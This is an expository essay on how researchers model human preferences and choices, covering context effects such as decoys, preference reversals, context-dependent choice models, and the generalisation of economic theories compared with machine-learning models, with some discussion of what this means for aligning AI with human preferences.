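Conflict pairs, in which the most important attribute favours one option and all the rest favour the other, are much more informative than random pairs. Suppose again that a person follows a strict order 80% of the time. Twenty answers to conflicts like the one between flats A and B would have an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that she doesn't weigh the three attributes equally. Only one random pair in 28 is such a conflict, so a test would need about 560 random pairs to include twenty of them.

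These answers still wouldn't rule out weights of 4, 2 and 1. To do that, a researcher can shrink the advantage on the top attribute and increase the disadvantages on the others. Suppose one flat is a minute closer to work, and another is £400 cheaper and much brighter. Someone who puts commute first, however small the difference, will take the closer flat, while someone with steep but ordinary weights will switch to the other flat at some point as the trade-off becomes more lopsided.

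A researcher who doesn't know in advance which rules to compare can fit several models, find pairs of options for which equally accurate models predict different choices, and ask people about those pairs. The GPS models, for instance, differed on whether changing a device's brand would help or hurt it. Dzyabura developed a method that uses a person's answers so far to choose the question that should reveal the most about their screening rule. In a web survey for an American car manufacturer, these questions were better for estimating heuristic rules than questions based on the cars in the market, and the heuristic rules then predicted new decisions better than additive rules did.

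Testing for interactions requires a design that varies attributes together. Green and Srinivasan describe "compromise" designs, which measure a few chosen interactions without showing every combination, and suggest that interactions may matter most for food, drinks, cosmetics and styling. But an interaction in people's ratings may only reflect how they use the rating scale. In *The Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions*, Birnbaum (1974) asked people how likeable someone described by two adjectives would be. Each adjective had a bigger effect when the other was more likeable, but stretching parts of the scale could remove this interaction. Birnbaum ran four experiments to test whether it came from how people combined the adjectives or how they used the scale. In one kind of task, people rated the difference in likeableness between two adjectives.

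Some interactions in ratings make no difference to choices. If a tenant multiplies her scores for light and quiet, she ranks flats exactly as she would by adding the logarithms of those scores, so an additive model can predict every choice. A choice that reverses when a feature shared by both options changes is better evidence against an additive rule. Suppose a researcher offers her a light flat or a dim one that is £50 a month cheaper, first with both flats 20 minutes from work and then with both 40 minutes away. An additive model predicts the same choice each time. If she values light at £10 a month near work and £70 far from it, she would take the dim flat first and the light one second. If she does so consistently, no rescaling of her utilities can make them additive.

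## How the choice situation changes what people prefer

An additive model gives each flat a utility that does not depend on which other flats are available. With such utilities, the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to larger choice sets satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), so the odds between flats A and B are the same in any two choice sets S and T that contain both:

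P(A | S) / P(B | S) = P(A | T) / P(B | T)

where P(A | S) is the chance that a person picks A from S. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people's choices often break this rule, and that they break it in regular ways.

### What a third flat can do

Suppose flat A costs £900 and is 40 minutes from work, flat B costs £1,000 and is 20 minutes away, and the two are otherwise alike. Half of a city's tenants would take each. Under IIA, A and B must keep equal shares when a third flat comes on the market. These invented shares break the rule in three ways:

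| Third flat | Take A | Take B | Take the third flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| £900, 40 minutes, next door to A | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| £950, 45 minutes | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| £1,075, 5 minutes | 30% | 45% | 25% |

The flat next door draws tenants only from A, which is a similarity effect. Tversky explained it in 1972 with a rule called elimination by aspects. A person picks an attribute at random, with important ones more likely to come up, drops every option that falls short on it, and repeats until one is left. Suppose a tenant starts with rent half the time and with commute the other half. If she starts with rent, she drops B and has to choose between two nearly identical flats, and if she starts with commute, she takes B. Tversky tested IIA on eight people who chose repeatedly among gambles, college applicants and patterns of dots. It held fairly well for the dots, but gambles and applicants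 drew choices mainly from the ones they resembled.

A similarity effect can appear in pooled data even if no one's utility depends on context. If half the tenants cared only about rent and half only about commute, their choices would produce the same shares.

The £950 flat is worse than A on both attributes, but it is cheaper than B. Researchers call such an option a decoy, and the resulting rise in A's share an attraction effect. If everyone had fixed utilities, a new flat could only take tenants away from A, so no mixture of such people can explain the rise. Huber, Payne and Puto first reported the effect in 1982. When they added a decoy to choices among six kinds of product, including cars, beer and restaurants, the share of the option that beat it rose by about nine percentage points on average.

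The £1,075 flat makes B the middle option, and B gains on A, which is called a compromise effect. *Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) predicted this effect on the theory that people who are unsure choose the option they can best justify. Brands did tend to gain share when they became the middle option, and the effect was stronger among participants who expected to justify their choices to others.

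### The dispute over the attraction effect

Most demonstrations of the attraction effect have described each product with two numbers, such as a price and a quality rating. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies with options that people could taste, see or recognise, and found the effect in none of them. In one study, participants tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid. Under this effect, adding a half-strength grape drink should have made normal grape more popular, but its share fell from 53% to 39%.

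They then kept the options the same and varied how they presented one attribute. Participants chose between a 73% chance of winning $197 and a 28% chance of winning $516, and some also saw a decoy, a 23% chance of $507. When the chances appeared as numbers, the decoy doubled the share of participants who chose the $516 gamble, from 14% to 28%. When the chances appeared as the shaded part of a wheel, the share rose only from 24% to 26%. With televisions, a decoy raised the share who chose the television it was meant to favor from 33% to 57% if participants saw numerical ratings of picture quality, but not if they saw photographs of the picture.

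Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried 91 times to produce the effect and found it reliably in 11, significantly fewer than studies of that statistical power should have found. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that a decoy works only under certain conditions. For example, people have to notice that the decoy is worse than one of the other two options, and must not already strongly prefer one of those two. Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2021) met these conditions in a study where people chose films by title, and still found no effect.

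The attraction effect can't require numbers, however, because animals show it, and so do people judging the size of shapes, as Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2022) point out in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*. They distinguish visual attributes that differ in quantity from those that differ in kind. People can easily see that one bar is longer than another, but find it harder to see that one film is a slightly worse version of another.

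*A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect in 24 display formats. The formats varied in layout, the order of the options, and whether attributes appeared as numbers or bar graphs. The 2,293 participants chose among goods such as laptops and paper towels. The effect was significant in 23 of the 24 formats. On average, people chose the target 1.5 times as often as its rival, so moving the decoy from one option to the other shifted the split between them by about 20 percentage points. The effect was weaker with bar graphs and when the rival was placed between the target and the decoy. It was also weaker for new products than for two taken from a study with strong effects.

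The attraction effect therefore seems real when people can easily see that one option beats another. This is usually harder in shops. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, looked for the effect in 3.6 million wine purchases at a British grocery chain. They used other customers' purchases in the same shop that day to infer which wines each shopper could have bought, and took each wine's quality from ratings on an app. They compared pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and the other better rated. When one of the pair beat the average of the remaining wines on both price and rating, its share rose by only one or two percentage points. Among frequent wine buyers, the effect nearly vanished.

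The wine study is observational, so shops with different ranges may also have had different customers, although the analysis controlled for the average price and quality on offer. Still, a learner that estimated context effects from a survey of unfamiliar products described by numbers would probably overestimate how much context affects experienced shoppers.

### Choosing, pricing and answering twice

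The form of a question can reverse a preference even when the options stay the same. In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic used pairs of gambles like this one:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

A safer gamble and a long shot were each worth about $3.95 on average. Many people chose the safer gamble but set a higher price on the long shot. Among 173 students, 73% did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer gamble. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979, the economists Grether and Plott tried to discredit the finding, but it persisted with real payments.

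No single utility function allows such a reversal, because someone who prices each gamble at the amount of money she likes equally well must set a higher price on the gamble she prefers. A common explanation is that people set a price by starting from the top prize and adjusting too little for the odds. If so, they weight the same attributes differently when pricing than when choosing, much as people in conjoint studies do when rating rather than choosing.

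People also change their answers when the question stays the same. In 1994, Hey and Orme asked 80 people to choose between 100 pairs of gambles on two occasions, and they repeated about 75% of their choices. If errors were independent and equally likely on every pair, that rate would mean people followed their own preferences about 85% of the time, so even a perfect model of those preferences would predict only about 85% of their choices.

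Moral judgements seem somewhat more stable. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated the questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10 to 18% of the time, and more often on cases they found difficult. The kidney models of Cousins and colleagues predicted around 90% of choices, which may therefore be close to the highest accuracy that people's consistency allows.

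### Four accounts of an unstable preference

Suppose a learner has seen the tenant's choices on a property website. The tenant then moves to a new city, where an agent shows her flats in person. Whether the learner can still predict her choices depends on why her earlier choices varied.

Perhaps she has a stable utility and answers with random error. The standard model multiplies the utilities in the Bradley–Terry formula by a number β, which measures how consistently she follows them. When β is zero, she picks at random, and the larger it is, the more reliably she picks the best option. If this model is right, her utility should carry over to the new city, and more answers will give a better estimate of it. In the kidney study, people changed their minds most on hard cases, which fits the model. But random error can't explain why decoys push choices in a predictable direction, or why people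 consistently overprice long shots.

The tenant may instead be using limited effort sensibly, which researchers call resource rationality. Farmer and colleagues (2016) argue that the attraction effect violates models in which people maximize fixed values, but that human decisions might still be optimal. For example, a tenant who isn't sure how much extra rent a shorter commute is worth can still see that A beats the decoy on both rent and commute. She may reasonably treat this as some evidence that A is good value. On this account, context should affect her more when she is in a hurry and less as she gets to know the new market, which fits the behavior of the frequent wine buyers.

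*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends building resource rationality into systems that learn preferences, partly so that choices people thought about for longer count for more. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, and a general preference for simple explanations can't replace it, according to a result the paper cites from Armstrong and Mindermann (2018). A person who always picks the option with the highest utility makes the same choices as a person who has the same utilities with the signs reversed and always picks the lowest. Both descriptions are about equally short, so simplicity gives a learner almost no reason to choose between them.

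More radically, the tenant may have no stored preference to report. In 1992, Payne, Bettman and Johnson argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever the question makes prominent. Lichtenstein and Slovic came to a similar view through their work on reversals. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice*, a study of decoys, describes preferences as "improvised as we go along". If so, the tenant's answers on the website may be a poor guide to her choices with an agent, and the learner would have to model how each way of asking shapes the answer, except for choices she has made so often that she has settled on an answer. The wine data also fit this account, because frequent buyers have less to construct.

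Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that people construct preferences, but argue that they construct them from reasons and values. In their model, a person evaluates the options by several standards, combines those standards as far as she can, and then decides. Suppose the tenant pays extra for light because she works at home. If her job in the new city is in an office, she may stop paying for it. A learner given her reason could predict this, while one given only her partworths would predict that she keeps paying.

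Combining the standards may also fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a richer one without political freedom. She may think neither is better, yet not be indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, adding £10 to either option would make her prefer it, but it wouldn't. A utility function can't represent this, because it either ranks one option above the other or scores them equally.

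### Preferences as a target for AI

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI developers should stop using people's preferences as the target for alignment and instead align each system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate these standards. Developers would use reward learning only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

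In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a preference ordering mixes values with impulses, addiction and social pressure. Someone who puts her career before her relationships has the same ordering whether she is ambitious or giving in to other people's expectations. They propose "thick models of value", which would record why people care about something and how their values support one another. They expect these models to generalize better to new situations, but acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

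The criticism is stronger than the evidence for the alternative. A learner would still need to find out what people's values are, and people's stated reasons may depend on the question as much as their choices do. Someone would also have to judge whether an assistant had met the agreed standard, and a decoy could influence that judgement too. A richer representation would also have to leave some things out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that a list of all a person's comparisons could express any preference, but would take up enormous space and give little or no guidance in a new situation.

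### The cost of letting utility depend on the choice set

A learner can represent context effects without knowing what causes them, by replacing the fixed utility u(x) with u(x, S), the utility of option x in choice set S. The formula for the chance of choosing x otherwise stays the same. If each set can have its own utilities, this model can fit any pattern of choices at all, but it predicts nothing about a set it hasn't seen. To make predictions, researchers split the utility into parts:

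u(x, S) = v(x) + Σ v(x | y) + Σ v(x | y, z) + …

Here v(x) is the option's own utility, v(x | y) is the effect of another option y on that utility, and v(x | y, z) is the further effect of having both y and z available. Leaving out the later terms gives a smaller model. *DeepHalo* explains that the effects of single options are enough to account for similarity and attraction effects. A compromise effect needs a term for pairs, because flat B is in the middle only when there are flats on both sides of it.

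A formula in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* gives the number of parameters for n options when the model includes terms up to order p:

Σ C(n, q − 1)(n − q), for q from 1 to p

where C(n, q − 1) is the number of ways to pick q − 1 options out of n.

| Effects in the model | 10 flats | 20 flats |
|---|---|---|
| Own utility only | 9 | 19 |
| Plus effects of single other flats | 89 | 379 |
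| Plus effects of pairs | 404 | 3,609 |
| All effects | 4,097 | 9,437,185 |

The learner also needs data from choice sets of different sizes. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* proves that without it, even the effects of single options are impossible to identify. Suppose people choosing among three options split 80%, 10% and 10%. IIA implies that the favourite would beat either of the others by eight to one if only those two were offered, but without IIA those odds could be anything. A reward model trained only on pairs has the same problem, because its data can't fully separate an answer's own appeal from the influence of the answer beside it.

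One way to shrink the model is to make it low-rank, which means giving each option two short lists of numbers, one for how it influences other options and one for how they influence it. To find option A's effect on option B, the model multiplies each number in A's first list by the matching number in B's second list and adds the products. With 120 options and two numbers in each list, this model has at most 476 free parameters, compared with 14,279 if every effect is separate.

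Another way is to let context change the weights on attributes. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* recounts an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which people were more willing to drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $10 purchase than on a $120 one. The time and money were the same, but $5 seemed to matter less beside a high price. The linear context logit, from *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, turns this idea into a formula:

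weights in set S = θ + A × (average attributes of the options in S)

Here θ is a list of basic weights, and A is a matrix of how much the average level of each attribute changes each weight. With d attributes, the model has d² + d parameters, however many options there are, so it has 12 for three attributes and 110 for ten. If A is low-rank, the number grows only in proportion to d.

In the tenant's original choice, £100 off the rent was worth 1.0 to her, and flat A led flat B by 0.5, which gave A a 62% chance against B. Adding a flat at £1,400 raises the average rent by £150. If a single entry in the table A lowers her weight on rent by 0.4 for each £100 of that increase, £100 off is now worth only 0.4 to her. Her preference then reverses, with B leading by 0.1 and A's chance against B falling to about 48%.

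The same model has trouble with compromise effects, because within any one choice set it is still a weighted sum. In the earlier table, each minute saved on the commute adds £5 to the rent, both from A to B and from B to the £1,075 flat. Any weights that put B above A must therefore put the £1,075 flat above B, so B can never come first. *DeepHalo* avoids this problem by using a neural network that applies the same calculation to every option's attributes. Each layer adds one order of interaction, so a modeller can stop at the effects of pairs, without needing a separate parameter for every pair.

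Learning how context changes the weights requires variety between choice sets as well as within them. With three attributes, the linear context logit needs at least four sets whose average attribute values don't all lie in one plane. If average rent and average commute always rose and fell together across the tenant's searches, we couldn't tell which of them had changed her weights, however much data we had.

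### Whether a few numbers can describe context

Low-rank models have predicted well so far. In data on how people around San Francisco travelled to work and to shops, *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* firmly rejected IIA, and low-rank models predicted held-out choices better than the model with a separate effect for every pair of options. The same happened when people picked the odd one out from three nature photographs. But that study had only 3,355 answers about 120 photographs, far too few to estimate the pairwise model's 14,279 parameters well. A low-rank model could predict better there because it has less variance, even if the true effects were complicated.

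The named effects may also be related. Hasan and colleagues cite two studies in which attraction and compromise effects often occurred together, while similarity effects tended to be negatively correlated with both. If that pattern is general, a single number might capture much of the variation in all three.

The gain from modelling context varies widely. In *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, the linear context logit fitted significantly better than a model without context in four of seven data sets on preferences, and in all 13 on how people form connections in social networks. Significance means little with samples this large, so the accuracy of predictions is more informative. The table gives the average position of the option people chose in each model's ranking, where 0 is the top, 1 is the bottom and lower is better:

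| Model | Hotel bookings | Hypothetical cars |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 0.386 | 0.294 |
| Weights that depend on context | 0.380 | 0.266 |
| Several groups with different fixed weights | 0.320 | 0.293 |
| Several groups, with context | 0.320 | 0.280 |

In the hotel data, accounting for different groups of people improved predictions about eleven times as much as accounting for context, and adding context to a model that already included groups improved them almost no further. In the car data, accounting for context improved predictions, while accounting for groups barely helped. This difference fits the evidence on decoys, since the car data came from a survey about invented vehicles and the hotel data recorded real bookings.

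These models can include only the context that someone recorded. Hasan and colleagues found that the order of the options changed the strength of the attraction effect, and Frederick and colleagues found that photographs removed it, but a table of rents and commutes would include neither the order nor the photographs. The hotel and car tests also used a random share of the same data, so they measured how well a few numbers describe context only for the kinds of choice set the model had already seen.

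## Simple and flexible models tested on new kinds of choices

The hotel and car tests used new choices of a familiar kind. To find out whether unfamiliar kinds of choices reveal complexity that familiar ones don't, researchers have to fit a model to one kind and test it on another. Much of the best evidence comes from gambles. A short list of prizes and probabilities describes a gamble completely, so researchers can compare data from different laboratories and countries more easily than with flats or cars.

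### Two theories of gambles

Expected utility theory assigns a utility to each prize and averages the utilities, weighting each by the prize's probability. In a common version, one parameter controls how quickly the utility of an extra dollar shrinks as the prize grows. For example, if utility is the square root of the prize, a person values a 50% chance of $100 at $25. The $25 is her certainty equivalent, the sure payment she likes as much as the gamble.

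Cumulative prospect theory, in a common version, has four parameters. Two of them set the shape of the utility curve, one for gains and one for losses. The other two, δ and γ, turn a probability p into a decision weight:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

If δ is 1 and γ is 0.5, a 1% chance gets a weight of 9%, which would help explain why people buy lottery tickets. If both are 1, the weight equals the probability, and the theory becomes a form of expected utility.

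### Loosening the theories step by step

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, measured how much accuracy such theories lose by being simple. They used people's choices on 9,831 problems, each with two gambles to choose from. Earlier studies had less than a thirtieth as many problems. An average of 16 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk answered each problem, according to *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019).

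Peterson and colleagues then built neural networks that could each represent only one class of theory. The network for expected utility could learn a utility curve of any shape, but it had to multiply each prize's utility by its probability and add up the results. Networks for broader classes had fewer restrictions. The researchers fitted each network to about 9,000 problems and tested it on about 1,000 others. The table shows how often some of the networks predicted which gamble most people would choose:

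| What the network could learn | Majority choices predicted |
|---|---|
| One utility curve (expected utility) | 81.4% |
| A utility curve and a probability curve (prospect theory) | 82.3% |
| A mixture of two utility curves and two probability curves | 84.2% |
| Any function of both gambles (context-dependent) | 84.8% |

Another network could use any function to value a gamble, but the value could not depend on the alternative. Measured by squared error, it improved on prospect theory by more than prospect theory improved on expected utility. Letting the value of one gamble depend on the other brought the largest improvement.

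Even so, removing every restriction added only 3.4 percentage points to the accuracy of expected utility. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable. If 60% of people prefer a gamble, a majority of a random group of 16 will prefer it only 72% of the time.

Most of the benefit of context came from letting the utility of a prize depend on all the prizes in both gambles. The mixture model does this compactly. One of its utility curves gives losses extra weight, one of its probability curves exaggerates small chances, and the two gambles determine how much the model uses each curve. It also uses a fixed probability for choices in which one gamble is plainly better. The mixture model predicted about as well as the unrestricted network and needed less data. People's choices were therefore more complex than any one classic theory allows, but a few classic curves and a rule for combining them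 captured nearly all of the extra complexity found with the network.

When fitted to only as many problems as earlier studies had, the theories designed by people predicted better than the networks, as the trade-off between bias and variance would suggest. Peterson and colleagues think small data sets may have kept psychologists' theories simple. But their test problems came from the same source as the problems used for fitting, and the same kind of online worker answered both sets.

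### The same kind of gamble, different people

Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, tested such networks on data from a laboratory study in which 446 people in Israel had answered 150 problems in the same format. They trained one network on the online choices and another on the laboratory choices, and tested both on each data set. Because 150 problems are too few to train a network from scratch, they first trained the laboratory network on artificial choices generated by BEAST, a model psychologists had designed by hand.

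The table gives each model's typical error, in percentage points, in predicting the share of people who would choose a gamble. Each figure is the square root of the average squared error that Thomas and colleagues report.

| Model | Error on laboratory choices | Error on online choices |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 9.9 | 15.9 |
| Network trained on laboratory choices | 7.3 | 16.6 |
| Network trained on online choices | 13.9 | 11.4 |
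| Laboratory network with added noise | 12.0 | 12.4 |

The laboratory network was more accurate than BEAST on laboratory choices and slightly less accurate on online ones. The online network had learned from far more problems, but it predicted laboratory choices worse than both BEAST and the laboratory network. Its error was even higher, at 15.4 points, on a later set of laboratory data. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) reports that the participants in that later set were mostly undergraduates.

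The two groups differed most when one gamble was clearly better. One gamble dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more. In the laboratory, typically 84 to 100% of people chose the dominant gamble, compared with 62 to 97% online. Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants had similar preferences but answered less carefully. They modelled this by assuming that 28% of online participants guessed and the rest followed the laboratory pattern less consistently. Where the laboratory network predicted that 95% of people would choose a gamble, the adjusted model predicted 76%. With only two parameters, this adjustment closed more than half of the gap between the laboratory network and the networks trained online.

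So the online network had probably learned a good deal about how carelessly people answer online, as well as how they value gambles. Dominated gambles were also among the problems where Peterson's unrestricted network had most outperformed simpler theories, so careless answers may explain part of its advantage. A learner that used the online network to advise a careful investor would treat other people's guesses as part of her preferences.

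### How much a theory captures and how much it rules out

An accuracy of 81% is hard to interpret without knowing how predictable people are. In 2022, the economist Drew Fudenberg and colleagues introduced a measure called completeness, which compares a theory with a flexible model fitted to the same data:

completeness = (error of guessing − error of the theory) / (error of guessing − error of the flexible model)

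A theory that does no better than guessing scores 0%, and one that matches the flexible model scores 100%. A theory can score 100% and still be incomplete if the flexible model misses something.

In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to two-player games in which each player chooses between two options and both players' payoffs depend on both choices. They collected 93,460 decisions from 4,900 people in 2,416 games. Each person played 20 games without feedback between games, so they had little chance to learn from experience.

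The classic theory for such games is Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best response to the other's. Behavioural theories assume less reasoning. Suppose option A pays Ann $30 if Bob picks C and $10 if he picks D, while option B pays her $16 either way. If she assumes Bob picks at random, she expects $20 from A and chooses it. If she thinks one step further and sees that Bob's payoffs favour D, she chooses B. These theories also allow for risk aversion and noise, which makes people less likely to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

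Nash equilibrium had a completeness of 22%. A theory with one step of reasoning, risk aversion and a fixed amount of noise reached 82%. Zhu and colleagues then let a neural network adjust the noise to each game, including the noise that players expect from their opponents. This model reached 96% with two steps of reasoning. Letting the depth of reasoning vary as well added only one percentage point.

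The fixed theory therefore mainly missed that people follow their interests more consistently in some games than in others. When it is easy to see which option is better, a difference in expected utility affects people's choices much more than the same difference does in a harder game. Zhu and colleagues built an index of a game's difficulty from features such as the number of equilibria and how unequal the payoffs are. People took longer over games that scored higher on the index, and in a second experiment they also reported being less certain of their choices. These correlations were weak, between 0.21 and 0.24, so the index captures only part of what makes a game hard.

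A theory flexible enough to fit anything can score high on completeness. *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2023) therefore proposes also measuring a theory's restrictiveness, by fitting it to artificial data. A theory that fits artificial data badly rules out a lot, which makes its success with real behaviour more impressive. The paper favours theories that rule out many patterns but still allow the ones people actually show.

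Neither measure identifies what a theory is missing. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024) point out in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* that finding a readable rule can be much harder than predicting choices. Suppose someone buys a car if it has at least a certain number of features from a private list. A computer can efficiently find weights that predict her decisions, but there is probably no efficient general method for finding a list that fits them. A learner could therefore predict her decisions well without finding her simple rule.

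### A model for any experiment

A flexible model might handle unfamiliar choices better if it learned from many kinds of experiment. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tested this by further training Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. In these experiments, 60,092 people made more than ten million choices about gambles, memory, learning and other matters. The researchers left the original parameters unchanged and trained only added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

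They scored each model by the probability it gave to the responses people actually made. The table converts their scores into a typical probability (the geometric mean):

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialized psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
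| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | not tested |

In the second test, people did a task that was in the training data, but with a story about magic carpets instead of spaceships. In the third, they chose repeatedly among three options with uncertain rewards. Centaur also did well on six more experiments that were not in its training data, including ones on moral decisions and economic games.

The tests are less demanding than they appear. The transcripts contained no tasks of the third kind with exactly three options, but Binz and colleagues note that some had two and others had more than three, so Centaur could have managed by interpolating between familiar cases. Centaur also had each person's earlier choices in the same experiment when it predicted the next one, so part of its success may come from picking up individual habits, such as repeating the last answer. Centaur did improve on Llama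 on the reasoning questions, which were the most unfamiliar. But those questions were based on the Law School Admission Test, which normally offers five answers. If these did too, spreading the probability evenly would have scored 20%.

Centaur shows that a very flexible model can generalize to new experiments that resemble its training experiments, at least when the training experiments are numerous and varied. It is harder to tell how different the new experiments were from the old ones, especially since Llama's original training data may have included descriptions of similar studies.

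### From one group of people to another

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, compared simple and flexible models under more controlled conditions, using data on 44 groups of people from 14 papers. Everyone had given certainty equivalents for gambles with two possible outcomes. The simple models were expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, and the flexible ones were two general-purpose algorithms. One was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and the other was kernel regression, which predicts the value of a gamble from the values of similar ones.

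When the models were fitted to some answers from a pool and tested on others from the same pool, the algorithms did slightly better than the two economic theories. Both algorithms had lower errors than either theory in 38 of the 44 pools.

Andrews and colleagues then fitted each model to one pool and used it to predict another. The resulting error is the model's transfer error. Because some pools are harder to predict than others, they also divided it by a benchmark:

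normalized transfer error = error on the new pool after fitting to the old one / lowest error of any model fitted to the new pool

A value of 1 means the model predicts the new pool as well as the best model fitted to that pool. The 2023 version of the paper introduced the measure under this name, and the 2025 version calls it transfer shortfall.

To forecast how well a model would predict a pool that nobody has studied yet, the researchers fitted it to each of the 44 pools and tested it on each of the others, which gave 44 × 43, or 1,892, errors. They took the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which contains 90% of these errors. If a 45th pool from the same source is added, a random pair from all 45 excludes it with probability 43/45, and the error for that pair then has a 90% chance of being in the range. Since the new pool is no different in principle from the others, the range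 has at least a 0.9 × 43/45, or 86%, chance of containing the error when a model fitted to one of the old pools predicts the new one.

| Model | Free parameters | Average error within a pool, relative to the random forest | Normalized error across pools (86% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1 | 1.21 | 1.04 to 2.14 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 4 | 1.06 | 1.02 to 2.62 |
| Random forest | no fixed number | 1 | 1.02 to 6.42 |

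Kernel regression had an interval of 1.02 to 5.33. The lower ends are nearly the same for all the models, so a flexible model can transfer well if the two pools are a good match. The random forest and prospect theory had similar errors in many pairs, but in the worst case the random forest's error was nearly 33 times that of prospect theory. Expected utility was the least accurate of the three within a pool, but it had the lowest upper limit across pools.

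The intervals assume that the new pool comes from the same source as the old ones. Andrews and colleagues also found that prospect theory kept its advantage in the worst cases under a wide range of departures from that assumption.

### Changing the people or changing the gambles

These failures do not seem to come mainly from overfitting to the people in the training data. A flexible model could learn quirks of one group, such as a fondness for certain digits, that don't apply to the next. Andrews and colleagues tested this explanation using a study by l'Haridon and Vieider that had asked people in 30 countries about almost exactly the same 28 gambles. If overfitting to people were the main problem, the algorithms should have transferred badly between countries, but the intervals for their transfer errors were indistinguishable from those of the economic theories.

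The researchers then split the same data by gamble, fitting each model to everyone's answers about one gamble and using it to predict their answers about another. The algorithms could predict new people's answers but failed on new gambles, where the economic theories beat them by an even larger margin than in the main comparison.

Andrews and colleagues explain why with an invented example. Suppose people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3, and both expected utility and a decision tree learn from this single fact. If another group values the same gamble at $4, both models predict $3 and are off by a dollar. Now suppose a new gamble pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. Expected utility predicts just under $11, because it relates the value of any gamble to its prizes and probabilities. The tree predicts $3, because $3 is the only value in the data it learned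 from.

Larger random forests have a similar limitation. Their predictions are averages of answers in the data they were fitted to, so they can never exceed the highest of those answers. The predictions of the kernel regression in this study instead shrink towards zero for gambles unlike any in its data. In three of the 44 pools, every gamble had the same two prizes and only the probabilities differed. When the researchers fitted the models to one of these three pools, the random forest's error on other pools averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory. When they fitted the models to one of the remaining pools, it averaged about 1.4 times.

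Prospect theory's advantage also had little to do with inflexibility. According to Andrews and colleagues' summary of Fudenberg, Gao and Liang's work on restrictiveness, the theory has four parameters but rules out very few ways of valuing gambles with two prizes. A model with few parameters can be flexible on the kinds of choices it has data for and still make sensible predictions about new kinds.

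### Simple structure or a gentler failure?

One conclusion from these studies is that people's preferences have a simple structure, and that models which capture it will generalize. Expected utility fitted to a single gamble can predict choices about quite different ones because it correctly assumes that people prefer more money to less and value a gamble somewhere between its worst and best outcomes. Andrews and colleagues cite a similar result for programmes that pay families to send children to school or meet other conditions. In new settings, models based on economic theory gave better policy recommendations than flexible ones did.

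But simplicity alone doesn't make a model generalize. The tree that predicts $3 for every gamble is simpler than expected utility, and it fails completely on the new gamble. Having the right assumptions built in helped expected utility, and economists and psychologists have worked on those assumptions for almost 300 years. No theory of how people value flats has been tested as thoroughly. An additive model of a tenant's preferences could be as simple as expected utility and still extrapolate badly if it wrongly assumed that light is worth the same to her wherever she lives.

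The other possible conclusion is that both kinds of model miss something about people, and the simple ones just lose less accuracy on new kinds of choices. The results for expected utility support this. Refitting it to the new pool never reduced its error by more than a factor of 1.75. In its worst case, its error was 4.44 times the benchmark, so it would have been at least 2.5 times the benchmark even after refitting. The theory itself must therefore have fit that pool poorly. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the benchmark models were fitted and scored on the same answers. But expected utility also had a 21% higher average error than the random forest when the researchers tested both on new answers from the same pool. Its error is stable across pools partly because it makes the same mistakes in each one.

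These conclusions are compatible, and the evidence partly supports both. Expected utility and prospect theory capture regularities that hold across many gambles, while Peterson and colleagues found further regularities that appear only in a broad data set. The narrower the data, the more a flexible model has to extrapolate to unfamiliar gambles. When Andrews and colleagues fitted the models to three pools instead of one, the random forest's disadvantage shrank. They used off-the-shelf algorithms with default settings, so a neural network with some economic theory built in might do better than either kind of model they tested.

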